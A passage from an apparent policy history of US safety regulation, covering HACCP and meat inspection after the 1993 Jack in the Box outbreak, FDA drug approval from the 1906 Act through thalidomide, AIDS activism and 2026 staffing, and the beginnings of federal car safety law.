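The managers also verify that the system works, for example by checking the thermometers and sending samples to a laboratory. Finally, they keep records, so an inspector can review the past month as well as the day of the visit. These steps make up today's seven principles. The original version had three: analyse the hazards, find the control points and monitor them.

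A canner can kill bacteria by heating the sealed can, but a plant that grinds raw meat has no such step and depends on the slaughterhouse before it and the cook after it. Stier and Sperber therefore reject the idea that HACCP can make raw meat free of dangerous bacteria. A HACCP plan also protects only against the hazards that the company lists in it.

### Thirty years as a mostly voluntary method

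Pillsbury extended HACCP to its ordinary products after glass turned up in its farina, a cereal that parents fed to infants. It presented the method at a national conference in 1971, but few people showed immediate interest. That summer, canned soup caused cases of botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, and the canners' own trade association asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for regulations. The agency had Pillsbury train FDA inspectors for 11 days in the classroom and 10 in canning plants, and it issued rules for canned food in 1973.

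Canners were the only firms under such rules for about two decades. Large food companies adopted HACCP anyway, and Stier and Sperber, one of whom had worked on it at Pillsbury, credit industry rather than government with its spread. But companies with famous brands had more to lose than meat plants, whose raw beef usually reached customers without the plant's name on it. *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide* finds that little changed in the meat and poultry industry before 1993, although some people there were discussing HACCP. According to IFT, the food scientists' professional society, any treatments meat plants used against bacteria were meant to extend shelf life.

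### The Jack in the Box outbreak

On January 13, 1993, a doctor told Washington State's health department about a cluster of children with hemolytic uremic syndrome, a form of kidney failure that *E. coli* O157:H7 can cause. Within four days investigators had compared 16 patients with healthy neighbors of the same age and traced the illness to Jack in the Box, a hamburger chain. The chain began recalling its patties the next day. It recovered about 273,000, or 20 percent of the suspect meat, according to *Multistate Outbreak of Escherichia coli O157:H7 Infections from Hamburgers*, a report by the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

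CDC counted more than 500 laboratory-confirmed infections and four deaths in Washington, Idaho, California and Nevada. It later put the number of people ill at more than 700. Half of Washington's patients were seven and a half or younger. Investigators found the strain in 11 lots of patties the supplier had made on two days in November 1992. They traced the meat to six likely slaughter plants but did not find which one was responsible.

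The restaurants had also undercooked the hamburgers. Washington State required an internal temperature of 155°F, but the chain followed the lower federal recommendation of 140°F. The FDA raised its recommendation to 155°F after the outbreak. Jack in the Box hired a food safety specialist, David Theno, and became the first fast-food company to adopt HACCP.

Parents of the victims formed Safe Tables Our Priority, now called Stop Foodborne Illness. They joined a coalition of consumer, health and labor groups that had been seeking better meat inspection since 1986, and told their families' stories to reporters, officials and meat companies. Mike Espy, who had become Secretary of Agriculture days before he learned of the outbreak, flew to Seattle to meet the families.

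### A new meaning for an old word

Espy hired Michael Taylor, who had worked on HACCP rules for seafood at the FDA, to run the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the agriculture department's meat inspection agency. On September 29, 1994, Taylor told the American Meat Institute's convention that FSIS would treat raw ground beef containing *E. coli* O157:H7 as "adulterated". The law already banned the sale of adulterated meat, so he needed no new statute. The audience gave him "polite applause", according to Food Safety News' *Looking Back*.

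FSIS announced that it would test 5,000 samples from plants and shops. The institute and six other meat and grocery associations sued on November 1. They argued that FSIS had skipped the public comment required for new rules, that testing cost too much, and that the meat was dangerous only if people cooked it badly. But according to NASA, the meat and poultry industries lobbied for regulation after the outbreak to restore customers' confidence. A company could support a system of controls that it designed itself and still oppose a government test that made its product illegal.

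In *Texas Food Industry Ass'n v. Espy* (1994), a federal judge refused to halt the programme. He held that FSIS did not have to seek public comment because it was interpreting an existing law. Courts had earlier ruled that *Salmonella* did not make meat adulterated, because ordinary cooking kills it. The judge treated *E. coli* O157:H7 differently because many Americans consider a rare or medium hamburger properly cooked, and the bacteria could survive that cooking and kill the person eating it.

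### The 1996 rule and the *Salmonella* limit

In July 1996 FSIS issued *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems*, which required every meat and poultry plant under its authority to write and follow a HACCP plan. The rule covered about 6,500 federally inspected plants and 2,550 state-inspected ones. Large plants had to comply by January 1998, small ones by January 1999, and those with fewer than ten employees or very low sales by January 2000.

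Kingdon's theory fits this sequence well. Pillsbury had finished the method long before the outbreak, and an advisory committee had agreed on the seven principles in 1992. The outbreak and the parents' campaign created the pressure to make the method compulsory.

FSIS also set limits on *Salmonella* and tested the meat itself. A plant that failed three rounds of tests in a row would lose its inspectors and so could not legally sell meat. In 1998 and 1999 FSIS tested ground beef from Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas grinder. The limit was 7.5 percent of samples, but the first round found *Salmonella* in 47 percent and the second in 20.8 percent. When the company was about to fail a third time, FSIS prepared to withdraw its inspectors, and Supreme Beef sued.

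Supreme Beef said the *Salmonella* had arrived in the trimmings it bought. In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled in the company's favor. The law let FSIS act when insanitary conditions in a plant might have "rendered" meat harmful. The judges took this to mean harm that arose in the plant, so FSIS could not use the law to control the condition of raw materials. FSIS had argued that a plant buying dirtier meat needs stronger controls, and that grinding spreads bacteria from bad pieces to good ones. The court answered that FSIS had never measured the incoming meat, and that *Salmonella* did not make meat harmful under the law.

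The ruling took away the agency's power to shut a plant for failing the *Salmonella* tests. FSIS kept testing, and a bad result could still lead it to examine a plant's controls more closely. The *E. coli* policy stayed in force because it was based on a different part of the law.

### What happened to contamination and illness

FSIS regards its routine tests at federal plants as the best indicator of how often *E. coli* O157:H7 gets into ground beef. The test figures come from its *Unweighted E. coli O157:H7 percent positive values*, 2013 annual report and results for 2016 to 2018.

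| Year | Percent of routine samples positive |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.50 |
| 2001 | 0.80 |
| 2002 | 0.55 |
| 2004 | 0.18 |
| 2006 | 0.17 |
| 2008 | 0.44 |
| 2010 | 0.23 |
| 2013 | 0.10 |
| 2017 | 0.08 |
| 2018 (to early November) | 0.04 |

The steep fall began after 2001, by which time even the smallest plants had been under the HACCP rule for a year or more. In 2002 FSIS announced that the strain was more prevalent than previously thought and told beef plants to reassess their plans, many of which had not listed it as a likely hazard. This suggests that outside testing and pressure contributed more to the fall than simply having a plan did.

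Some of the fall may come from how FSIS chose its samples. FSIS's *Microbiological Testing Program for Escherichia coli O157:H7* explains that between 1998 and 2002 the agency excused some plants from sampling if they met certain criteria. If those were the cleaner plants, the early figures are too high. FSIS also adopted more sensitive tests over time, which would hide part of any improvement. The low rates after 2010 are harder to attribute to sampling, and the Consumer Federation of America (2015), a frequent critic of the industry, acknowledges that meat companies invested heavily in reducing the strain after 1994.

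The evidence on illness is less clear. Food Safety News, citing CDC, reports that *E. coli* illnesses have fallen by nearly 50 percent since 1997. Laboratories began looking for the O157:H7 strain more often after the 1993 outbreak, according to *Epidemiology of Escherichia coli O157:H7 Outbreaks, United States, 1982–2002* (Rangel, Sparling and colleagues, 2005), so there is no reliable earlier trend to compare with. Hotter cooking in restaurants would also have reduced illness without making the meat cleaner. By 2014 FSIS was reporting that illnesses from the strain had levelled off or risen over the previous 18 months.

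Illness from *E. coli* O157:H7 fell, but CDC's surveillance found that the *Salmonella* infection rate in 2010 was about the same as in the late 1990s. A plant could legally sell raw meat that tested positive for *Salmonella* but not ground beef that tested positive for *E. coli* O157:H7. The comparison is rough because people also catch *Salmonella* from eggs, vegetables and pets. The agriculture department's economists estimated that HACCP had cut foodborne illness by 20 percent by 2003, which is hard to reconcile with the *Salmonella* figures.

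Plants paid for their own plans, while taxpayers paid for the inspectors and the government's tests. The department's economists found that meat and poultry plants spent about $380 million a year between 1996 and 2000 to comply, plus $570 million on long-term investments. Small plants probably paid more per pound, since writing a plan and training someone to run it cost about the same regardless of output. FSIS offered them model plans and technical help. It is uncertain how many closed because of the rule.

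### Spinach and the growers' agreement

Vegetables were outside the agriculture department's inspection system, and the FDA had struggled for years to get authority over how farms grew them. In September 2006, bagged California spinach contaminated with *E. coli* O157:H7 made about 200 people ill and killed at least three. The FDA told Americans to stop eating fresh spinach, and sales collapsed.

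Growers and shippers wrote their own standards within months, while a California state senator was proposing compulsory ones. Under the Leafy Green Products Handler Marketing Agreement of 2007, companies that ship lettuce, spinach and similar crops promise to buy only from farms that test their water, keep a set distance from cattle and follow other rules. Joining is voluntary, but the terms bind a company once it signs. State auditors inspect the farms, and the shippers pay for this through fees. Companies that handle about 99 percent of California's leafy greens joined, and Arizona's growers adopted a similar agreement.

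This was faster than legislation because growers wrote the rules, and stricter than a pledge because they did not police themselves. Outbreaks continued. In spring 2018, romaine lettuce from the Yuma region, mostly in Arizona, sickened 210 people and killed five. Investigators found the strain in an irrigation canal near a large cattle feedlot. An agreement among vegetable companies gives them no power over a feedlot, just as a beef grinder has no power over a slaughterhouse.

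### The 2011 Act and the rules in 2026

The Food Safety Modernization Act, which President Barack Obama signed in January 2011, extended HACCP's approach to most other food plants that the FDA regulates. It also let the FDA order recalls, set standards for growing produce and require importers to check their foreign suppliers. An FDA adviser described the requirements for plants as "HACCP on steroids", though she said all the major American producers already had similar systems. The requirements took effect for the last group of businesses in 2018. In 2012 FSIS separately extended its ban to six more strains of *E. coli*, a change the parents' group had sought.

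The basic requirements remain in force in 2026, but the government has scaled back some food safety efforts. In April 2025 FSIS withdrew a proposal to treat raw chicken and turkey with high levels of certain *Salmonella* strains as adulterated. The proposal would have given the agency a power similar to the one it has over *E. coli* in beef. A month earlier the agriculture department had abolished the advisory committee that helped define the seven HACCP principles. The FDA's rule on tracing risky foods through the supply chain was due to take effect in January 2026, but Congress told the FDA not to enforce it before July 2028.

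Congress's audit office reported in January 2025 that the FDA had also missed its legal targets for inspecting food plants every year since 2018, partly because it had too few trained inspectors.

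## Drug approval: from the 1906 labelling law to proof of efficacy

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has judged the evidence that it is safe and that it works. This power, called premarket approval, does not cover most foods. Congress created it in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, each time after a drug had killed or maimed children. American doctors had started judging drugs for themselves a year before the labelling law of 1906.

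### The doctors' seal of acceptance

Junod, a historian at the FDA, reports in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that patent medicines made up 72 percent of American drug sales by 1900. Doctors were partly to blame, since only a few of some 250 medical journals refused to advertise such remedies in 1905. The American Medical Association (AMA) had asked the federal government to evaluate medicines, without success, so that year it set up its own Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry. Morris Fishbein, who later edited the association's journal, wrote that the council's main job was to advise the editor on which medicines to accept for advertising.

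Manufacturers paid the council a fee. The AMA's chemists checked whether a product contained what its maker said, and the council then considered its safety and struck out exaggerated claims. An accepted drug could carry the AMA's seal, and only drugs with the seal could be advertised in the journal. The council also published a yearly book of the products it had examined. *Propaganda for Reform*, a collection of its reports for physicians, included an index of products it had rejected.

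As with the Underwriters' Laboratories label, the pressure was commercial. Companies that sold through doctors needed to reach them, and the journal was one of the best ways to do so. Junod credits the council with making some progress against the commercialism that doctors thought was corrupting their journals and textbooks. But the council had no money for clinical studies, and the AMA did not let it demand them from manufacturers. It relied on the judgment of its members, who were eminent specialists, and gave the seal to drugs that only relieved symptoms.

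Patent medicine makers could ignore all this. They sold directly to the public through newspapers and shops, so losing the journal's pages did them little harm. Many would not reveal their formulas to anyone. The AMA could only warn people, in pamphlets and a book, *Nostrums and Quackery*.

The AMA ended the council's programme in 1955. It had also closed the laboratory that tested new drugs and stopped inspecting drug plants. Advertising in its journals then grew enormously. Whatever its motive, the AMA gained financially by giving up judging drugs, and no outside body could make it continue.

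### A fraud rule that protected Banbar

The 1906 Act required medicine makers to list any of eleven dangerous ingredients on the label, and many removed the ingredients instead. But after the Supreme Court's 1911 ruling and the Sherley Amendment, the government could not stop a false claim of a cure without proving that the seller meant to deceive.

A diabetes remedy called Banbar shows how hard it was to prove that a seller intended to defraud. It contained milk sugar and horsetail, a plant, and some diabetics took it instead of insulin, which would have kept them alive. The FDA seized it in the mid-1930s. The seller produced letters from grateful customers as proof that he believed in his product. Officials matched some of the letters with their writers' death certificates, which gave diabetes as the cause of death. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale.

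In 1933 reformers brought a bill to replace the Act before Congress. It would ban false claims of a cure whether or not the seller believed them, extend federal control to cosmetics and medical devices, and let inspectors into factories. The FDA campaigned for it with an exhibit of products that were legal under the old law, including Banbar, Radithor (a tonic containing radium) and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. A reporter called the exhibit "The American Chamber of Horrors", according to *Part II* of the FDA's official history. The bill still spent five years in Congress, which *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes as a long battle between interest groups. By 1937 the two sides had settled most of their arguments, but Congress had not passed the bill.

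### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

Sulfanilamide was the first of the sulfa drugs and worked well against streptococcal infections such as strep throat. Doctors had been giving it as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, normally used as an antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, which no law required, and sent out 633 shipments. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, notes that medical journals had already reported the solvent's dangers.

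On October 11, doctors in Tulsa told the AMA that patients were dying. The AMA's laboratory identified the poison, and the association issued warnings through newspapers and radio, but it could not recall the drug. In its first telegrams, Massengill asked druggists and doctors to return the bottles but did not mention that the drug could kill. The FDA insisted on a stronger message, then sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the rest. Some druggists had sold the elixir to customers they did not know. One inspector found a bottle on a fresh grave, where the dead man's family had left his medicines, as was the custom. Officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The part that people drank killed 105 patients, many of them children.

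The FDA had no power to seize a drug for being deadly, so it seized this one because "elixir" implied that the liquid contained alcohol, which it did not. Walter Campbell, who headed the agency, called this "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding". If Massengill had sold the product as a "solution", the agency would have had no charge to bring. The company's owner denied any responsibility, saying "there was no error in the manufacture of the product", and Watkins killed himself.

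Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June. Kingdon's theory explains most of the Act, which advocates had ready before the disaster, but it explains less of the most important section, the rules on new drugs. According to Ballentine, Congress added those rules because of the elixir, so the disaster changed what the law required as well as when it passed. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 Act, notes that scholars now routinely trace regulation to such tragedies and treat this explanation as an alternative to capture theory.

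The new section reversed the burden of proof on safety. A company had to send the FDA an application describing the drug's ingredients, its manufacture and the tests that showed it was safe, using "all methods reasonably applicable". Officials could keep the drug off the market if they found the tests inadequate, but they had to act within 60 days, or 180 if they asked for an extension. Otherwise, the company could start selling. The FDA's official history calls this premarket approval, but Junod writes, more exactly, that the law presumed most drugs would reach the market, with approval as the default.

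The law also did not require a company to show that its drug worked. Officials partly got around this by treating an ineffective drug for a serious disease as unsafe, because a patient who relied on it might die.

### Kefauver's hearings on prices

By the 1950s researchers had a much better way to test whether a drug worked. After the Second World War, Britain could not afford enough of the antibiotic streptomycin for all its tuberculosis patients, so the statistician Austin Bradford Hill chose at random which patients in a trial would receive it and compared them with the rest. Without random assignment, doctors tend to pick their healthier patients for a new treatment, which makes it look better than it is. Later trials were often "double-blind" as well. Neither patient nor doctor knew who was getting the drug, so their hopes could not affect the results.

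Drug companies mostly relied on doctors' informal impressions instead. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that a company doctor would hand samples to local practitioners and ask how they liked them. A typical reply was "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee exposed this almost by accident. In the late 1950s he began investigating drug prices, starting with the high markups on antibiotics. The companies answered that research was expensive and many products failed. Goodrich said they had "stepped right into the bear trap", because senators then asked what the research consisted of. Louis Lasagna, an expert on testing drugs, told them that properly controlled comparisons were "almost impossible to find". A former medical director of the drug company Squibb agreed that most research fails, but said the trouble was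 that companies "market so many of their failures".

Kefauver is close to Wilson's idea of a policy entrepreneur. His bill would have required companies to prove that their drugs worked, and would have weakened their patents to lower prices. The industry and the AMA both fought it. The AMA held that practising doctors should decide whether a drug worked, although its own council had evaluated this until a few years earlier. By the summer of 1962 the bill had lost most of its strength in committee.

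### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the Merrell company asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had just joined the agency. She recalled that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be "a very easy one" (WETA, *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, 2026).

Kelsey found the evidence of safety too thin and told the company so before the 60 days ran out. Each time Merrell sent more data, the review period restarted, and she again found something missing. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal reporting nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for a long time. She asked Merrell for proof that it would not harm a fetus. In November 1961 doctors in Germany linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and Merrell withdrew its application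 the following March. More than 10,000 children around the world were born with defects caused by the drug.

Merrell had meanwhile given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors, under a rule that let companies send out unapproved drugs for research. The doctors passed them on to about 20,000 patients, often without saying that the drug was experimental. The FDA identified 17 children born in the United States with defects linked to thalidomide.

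The American experience with thalidomide is some of the best evidence for the 1938 Act. West Germany, with less than a third of the American population, had thousands of cases of birth defects. The Act, passed after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, gave the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey the authority to keep asking questions until doctors abroad had discovered the harm. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, objects that the FDA had not rejected thalidomide and might well have approved it in the end. It is right that much depended on one reviewer and on timing. Approval after a 60-day review would still have put the drug in pharmacies a year before anyone knew it caused birth defects.

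### How the 1962 law differed from the disaster

Newspapers reported Kelsey's refusal in July 1962. President John F. Kennedy gave her a medal, and Kefauver's bill was revived. Kelsey later said that years of fighting over drug laws "suddenly melted away". Both houses passed the bill unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on October 10.

The main new requirement of the 1962 law was proof that a drug worked, but thalidomide worked well as a sedative and its problem was safety. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, the law came from Kefauver's hearings, which had begun as an inquiry into prices, and the final version left out most of what he had wanted to do about prices. The Cato Institute's article quotes two drug researchers who believe that even this law would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because animal tests would have had to use the right strain of rodent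 to detect the harm.

Critics are right that the efficacy rule had nothing to do with thalidomide, but other parts of the law did address what had happened in America. Companies had to tell the FDA before they tested a drug on people, and show from earlier studies, including animal tests, that the trial would be reasonably safe. Doctors had to supervise the tests themselves and could not pass the drug to colleagues. Senator Jacob Javits of New York added a rule that researchers obtain patients' informed consent. These changes would probably have prevented most of the harm from Merrell's samples.

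| | Before 1938 | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company had to show before selling a new drug | Nothing | That it was safe | That it was safe and worked as the label claimed |
| What happened if the FDA did nothing | The drug was already on sale | The company could sell it after 60 days | The drug stayed off the market |
| Kind of evidence | None | Any reasonable tests of safety | "Adequate and well-controlled" studies |

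The phrase in the bottom right of the table entered the bill in a last-minute compromise. The law required "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, which is a fairly low standard in American law, and drug companies accepted it. They did not see how much the description of the studies would matter, but a government lawyer did, and said it "gives us all kinds of power".

### Removing the drugs that did not work

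The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. The agency lacked the staff to re-examine them, so in 1966 it hired the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. Thirty panels of experts rated every claim made for each drug on a scale from "effective" to "ineffective".

Companies went to court to keep their products on the market, and Upjohn won an injunction to protect Panalba, a combination drug. The FDA also faced a formal hearing on every drug it wanted to remove. It responded with regulations that defined a well-controlled study and refused a hearing to any company that could not produce at least two such studies with positive results. The courts upheld this approach.

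Requiring a second trial reduces the risk that a useless drug will look effective through luck alone. If that risk is 1 in 40 in a single trial, the risk of it happening in both of two independent trials is 1 in 1,600.

By the end of 1971 the FDA had dealt with dozens of requests for hearings and had not found any company with enough evidence to justify one. The review eventually removed more than 1,000 drugs and combinations from the market. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, thought most of the old studies "inadequate beyond belief". The review proves that companies had been selling many drugs without good evidence that they worked, but it doesn't show how many patients were worse off, since some of these drugs may have worked and others may have been harmless.

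### The argument over delayed drugs

In a 1973 study, Sam Peltzman used trends in the drug market before 1962 to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 law (Mulligan 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*). He concluded that the law had cut the number from 41 a year to 16, a fall of about 60 percent.

Peltzman tested whether the law had reduced the number of new drugs by keeping out useless ones, which would have been a good result. If it had, the new drugs that remained should have held their sales better as doctors gained experience with them, but they did not. Drugs that the AMA's experts called ineffective also made up no smaller a share of sales after the law than before. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all the prescription drugs they bought.

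FDA officials replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same, and that the fall was mostly in minor variations on old ones. They also pointed out that new drugs were becoming rarer in other countries. The second reply is weaker, because Peltzman had found that American introductions fell 54 percent relative to British ones. In the 1970s William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, added to the criticism by documenting a "drug lag", in which useful drugs reached British patients years before they reached Americans.

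Peltzman's result still depends on his estimate of what would have happened without the law. The 1950s were an exceptional decade for new drugs, including many antibiotics and psychiatric drugs, so a projection from those years may be too high. His calculation is also weakest on rare catastrophes. He judged the losses from unsafe drugs before 1962 to be trivial next to the gains from new ones, but a single drug like thalidomide on sale in American pharmacies would have changed that comparison considerably. The law seems to have reduced the number of new drugs and delayed some good ones, but it remains unclear whether it caused more deaths than it prevented.

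His paper had a lasting influence on policy. The President's annual economic reports cited it in 1975, 1987 and 1989.

### Why companies defer to the FDA

The 1962 law gave the FDA a veto, but that alone does not explain why doctors, companies and foreign governments came to treat the agency's judgment as authoritative. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the agency, Daniel Carpenter argues that its main source of power is its reputation for competence and vigilance. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide did much to strengthen that reputation. A company that quarrels with an agency the public trusts is likely to do itself more harm than it does the agency.

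Concern for its reputation also gives the FDA reason to be slow. If it approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, whereas people who die because a good drug was delayed usually never learn that it would have helped them. This explanation fits drug regulation before the 1980s rather better than Stigler's, in which a regulator serves the industry. A critical review, Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*, praises Carpenter's history but finds the book less helpful on what motivates regulators.

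### AIDS activists and the demand for speed

AIDS changed the politics of drug approval because people were dying in large numbers while waiting for drugs, and they knew they were waiting. In 1986 a trial compared AZT with a placebo in 282 patients. Researchers stopped it early, after 19 people on placebo and one on AZT had died. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987, less than four months after receiving the application.

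The trial was a success for the method, but activists asked why dying people should have to risk getting a placebo. In October 1988 more than 1,000 protesters, organised by the group ACT UP, surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. They wanted access to drugs at the earliest stages of testing and a say in trial design.

The FDA gave way on some points. A 1987 rule had already let patients outside a trial receive certain experimental drugs, though Junod notes that it did not work well for large numbers of people. In the early 1990s a "parallel track" opened such drugs to more patients. But the agency refused to open every trial to any patient on a doctor's word, arguing that this would make trials less likely to give an answer.

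The most important change was a new kind of evidence, the surrogate endpoint. This is a measurement, such as a count of immune cells in the blood, that researchers expect to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. It gives an answer in months, while measuring survival might take years. Under a 1992 rule called accelerated approval, the FDA could approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint and require the company to confirm the benefit afterwards. The risk is that a drug improves the measurement without helping the patient. Some of the activists came to share that worry. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which former ACT UP members had founded, asked the FDA to hold back a new AIDS drug until its maker had run a larger trial.

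Unlike earlier public campaigns, which had asked for stricter safety laws, this one asked for looser rules. It succeeded because its members had at least as strong a claim to speak for patients as the agency did.

### Fees from the companies

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Companies would pay the FDA a fee when they applied for approval, and the agency would use the money to hire more reviewers and promise to decide on most applications by a deadline. The industry had resisted fees until it got that promise. Congress must renew the arrangement every five years, after the FDA and the industry negotiate the terms. Fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of the agency's work on human drugs.

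The fee is due whether or not the FDA approves the drug, the same protection that Merrill used at Underwriters' Laboratories. But drug companies negotiate the FDA's review targets, which Merrill's customers did not do with his. Patients' groups had also wanted faster reviews, so speed is not evidence of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. However, the agency depends on fees that the companies could ask Congress not to renew.

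Reviews became much faster in the 1990s. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the 1992 reforms had greatly benefited patients and companies with very little loss of safety. That year, Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, a finding that FDA staff disputed. Both findings could be true if faster reviews were beneficial on average but a few rushed decisions went wrong.

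Money alone was not enough to speed up approvals. After Congress introduced similar fees for generic drugs in 2012, the median time to approval rose from 32 months to 42 by 2015. Mulligan, who like Philipson worked as an economist in Donald Trump's first administration, suggests this was because faster approval of new drugs benefited everyone involved, while faster approval of generics took money from companies whose patents had expired.

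Exceptions to the standard process are now common. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that more than half of the products had used at least one special designation or expedited route, and that more than one in ten since 1992 had received accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint.

### The FDA in 2026

The requirement to prove that a drug works is 64 years old and still law, but the FDA now asks for less evidence than it once did. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, since 2017, approvals have most often been based on one study. The agency has now made a single trial its standard, according to *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a December 2026 column in Clinical Supply Leader. One large trial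 can be as convincing as two small ones, but it protects equally well against a chance result only if the FDA sets a much stricter threshold for success.

The agency is also short of staff. It lost many employees in 2025 through layoffs and early retirement, and had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Drug developers were finding the agency harder to deal with.

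The FDA has had no permanent commissioner since Marty Makary resigned in May. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, in November after Republican senators wavered, according to Scripps News' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026). The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, then resigned, effective December 4, and Sara Brenner, who had held the post before, took over. Some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). The FDA did appoint permanent directors earlier in the year for the centres that review drugs and biological products. The current fee agreement expires in September 2027.

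## Car safety: from voluntary engineering standards to the 1966 Act

Car makers in the United States, unlike drug companies, don't need the government to approve a new product's safety before they sell it. They certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the government later buys some models and crashes them to check. Congress created this system in 1966. Until then there were almost no federal rules on car safety, although engineers had been writing standards for car parts for more than fifty years.

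### Standards for parts and lessons for drivers

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) began standardising parts around 1910, mainly to help small manufacturers that bought most of their parts from suppliers. Its committees cut the number of lock washer types from about 800 to 16. They later set standards for headlights and, in 1955, seat belts. Engineers from the car companies and their suppliers did most of the work on these voluntary consensus standards.

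Safety campaigns focused on drivers instead of cars. Most high schools taught driving, police enforced speed limits, and advertisements, sermons and bumper stickers urged motorists to drive safely. According to Mashaw and Harfst's 2017 history of the federal regulator, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, the reformers of 1966 thought these efforts had failed.

The death rate fell from about 24 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921 to about 7 in 1950 and just under 5 in 1961. This was a decline of about 4 percent a year for forty years, during which roads, brakes and tires all improved. The rate then rose to 5.50 in 1966, partly because the baby boomers had started to drive. Over the same five years, annual deaths rose from about 36,000 to more than 50,000.

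### Crash research and the 1956 Ford

Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash as a cadet in the First World War, wanted to know why some people lived through accidents that should have killed them. In 1942 he published a study of eight people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. They had landed on things that gave way and so had stopped less abruptly.

The same arithmetic applies in a car. If a seat belt and the crumpling front of the car bring a person to a stop from 30 miles per hour over two feet, the force is about 15 times the pull of gravity. If the person's head stops from the same speed within one inch against a steel dashboard, the force is about 360 times gravity.

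DeHaven's project at Cornell University's medical college began with aircraft and moved on to cars in the early 1950s, using state police reports. The researchers found that people thrown out of a car were several times more likely to die than those who stayed inside, contrary to the popular belief that it was safer to be "thrown clear". Manufacturers fitted stronger door latches to their 1956 models.

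That year Ford also fitted a recessed steering wheel as standard, offered seat belts and padded dashboards as options, and advertised all of these heavily. Chevrolet outsold Ford, which soon dropped the safety theme, and much of the industry concluded that safety did not sell. Mashaw and Harfst list this belief among the assumptions behind the 1966 Act. The evidence for it was thin, because Chevrolet had a popular new V8 engine and many Ford buyers had ordered the safety options.

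### Nader, General Motors and the Senate

Ralph Nader, then a 31-year-old lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. In the first chapter, he accused General Motors of knowingly selling a dangerous car, the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear wheels could tuck under the body in a sharp turn. In the rest of the book, he drew on crash research to argue that people died in a "second collision", when their bodies hit the inside of the car, and that manufacturers already knew how to make it less deadly. He also attacked the SAE's standards as too weak and too close to the industry.

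The broader argument of Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* has held up better than its first chapter, which criticized the Chevrolet Corvair. A government-sponsored study in 1972 found that the early Corvair was no more likely to go out of control than similar cars of its time.

The Senate had taken up car safety before the book appeared. At a hearing in July 1965, Senator Robert Kennedy got General Motors' leaders to acknowledge that the company had spent about $1.25 million on safety research the year before, when its profit was $1.7 billion.

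General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader. They followed him and asked his acquaintances about his sex life and politics, according to *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*, an essay about how industries respond to regulation. Nader also said women had approached him to entrap him, but the company denied sending them. In March 1966 GM's president, James Roche, apologised before a Senate subcommittee, and Nader became famous.

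*Unsafe at Any Algorithm* treats the affair as part of a pattern in which an industry denies the harm, attacks its critic and then insists the market will solve the problem. This pattern fits car makers in the 1960s, but boiler and aircraft makers had asked for safety laws.

The car makers first offered to strengthen their own voluntary standards. After the scandal, Congress was unlikely to accept this, so their lobbyists turned to the wording of the bill and kept out criminal penalties. The Act also helped the companies by barring states from setting different standards on anything a federal standard covered. Both houses passed it unanimously, and President Lyndon Johnson signed it on September 9, 1966.

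Nader fits Wilson's idea of a policy entrepreneur better than almost anyone else. The scandal over General Motors' treatment of him helped the 1966 Act through Congress. No single crash prompted the law.

### Rules copied from engineers and government buyers

The Act gave a new agency, called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 1970, the power to make companies develop safety technology they would not have developed on their own. The agency's first rules were far more modest. Congress ordered it to issue them by January 31, 1967, and to base them on "existing safety standards".

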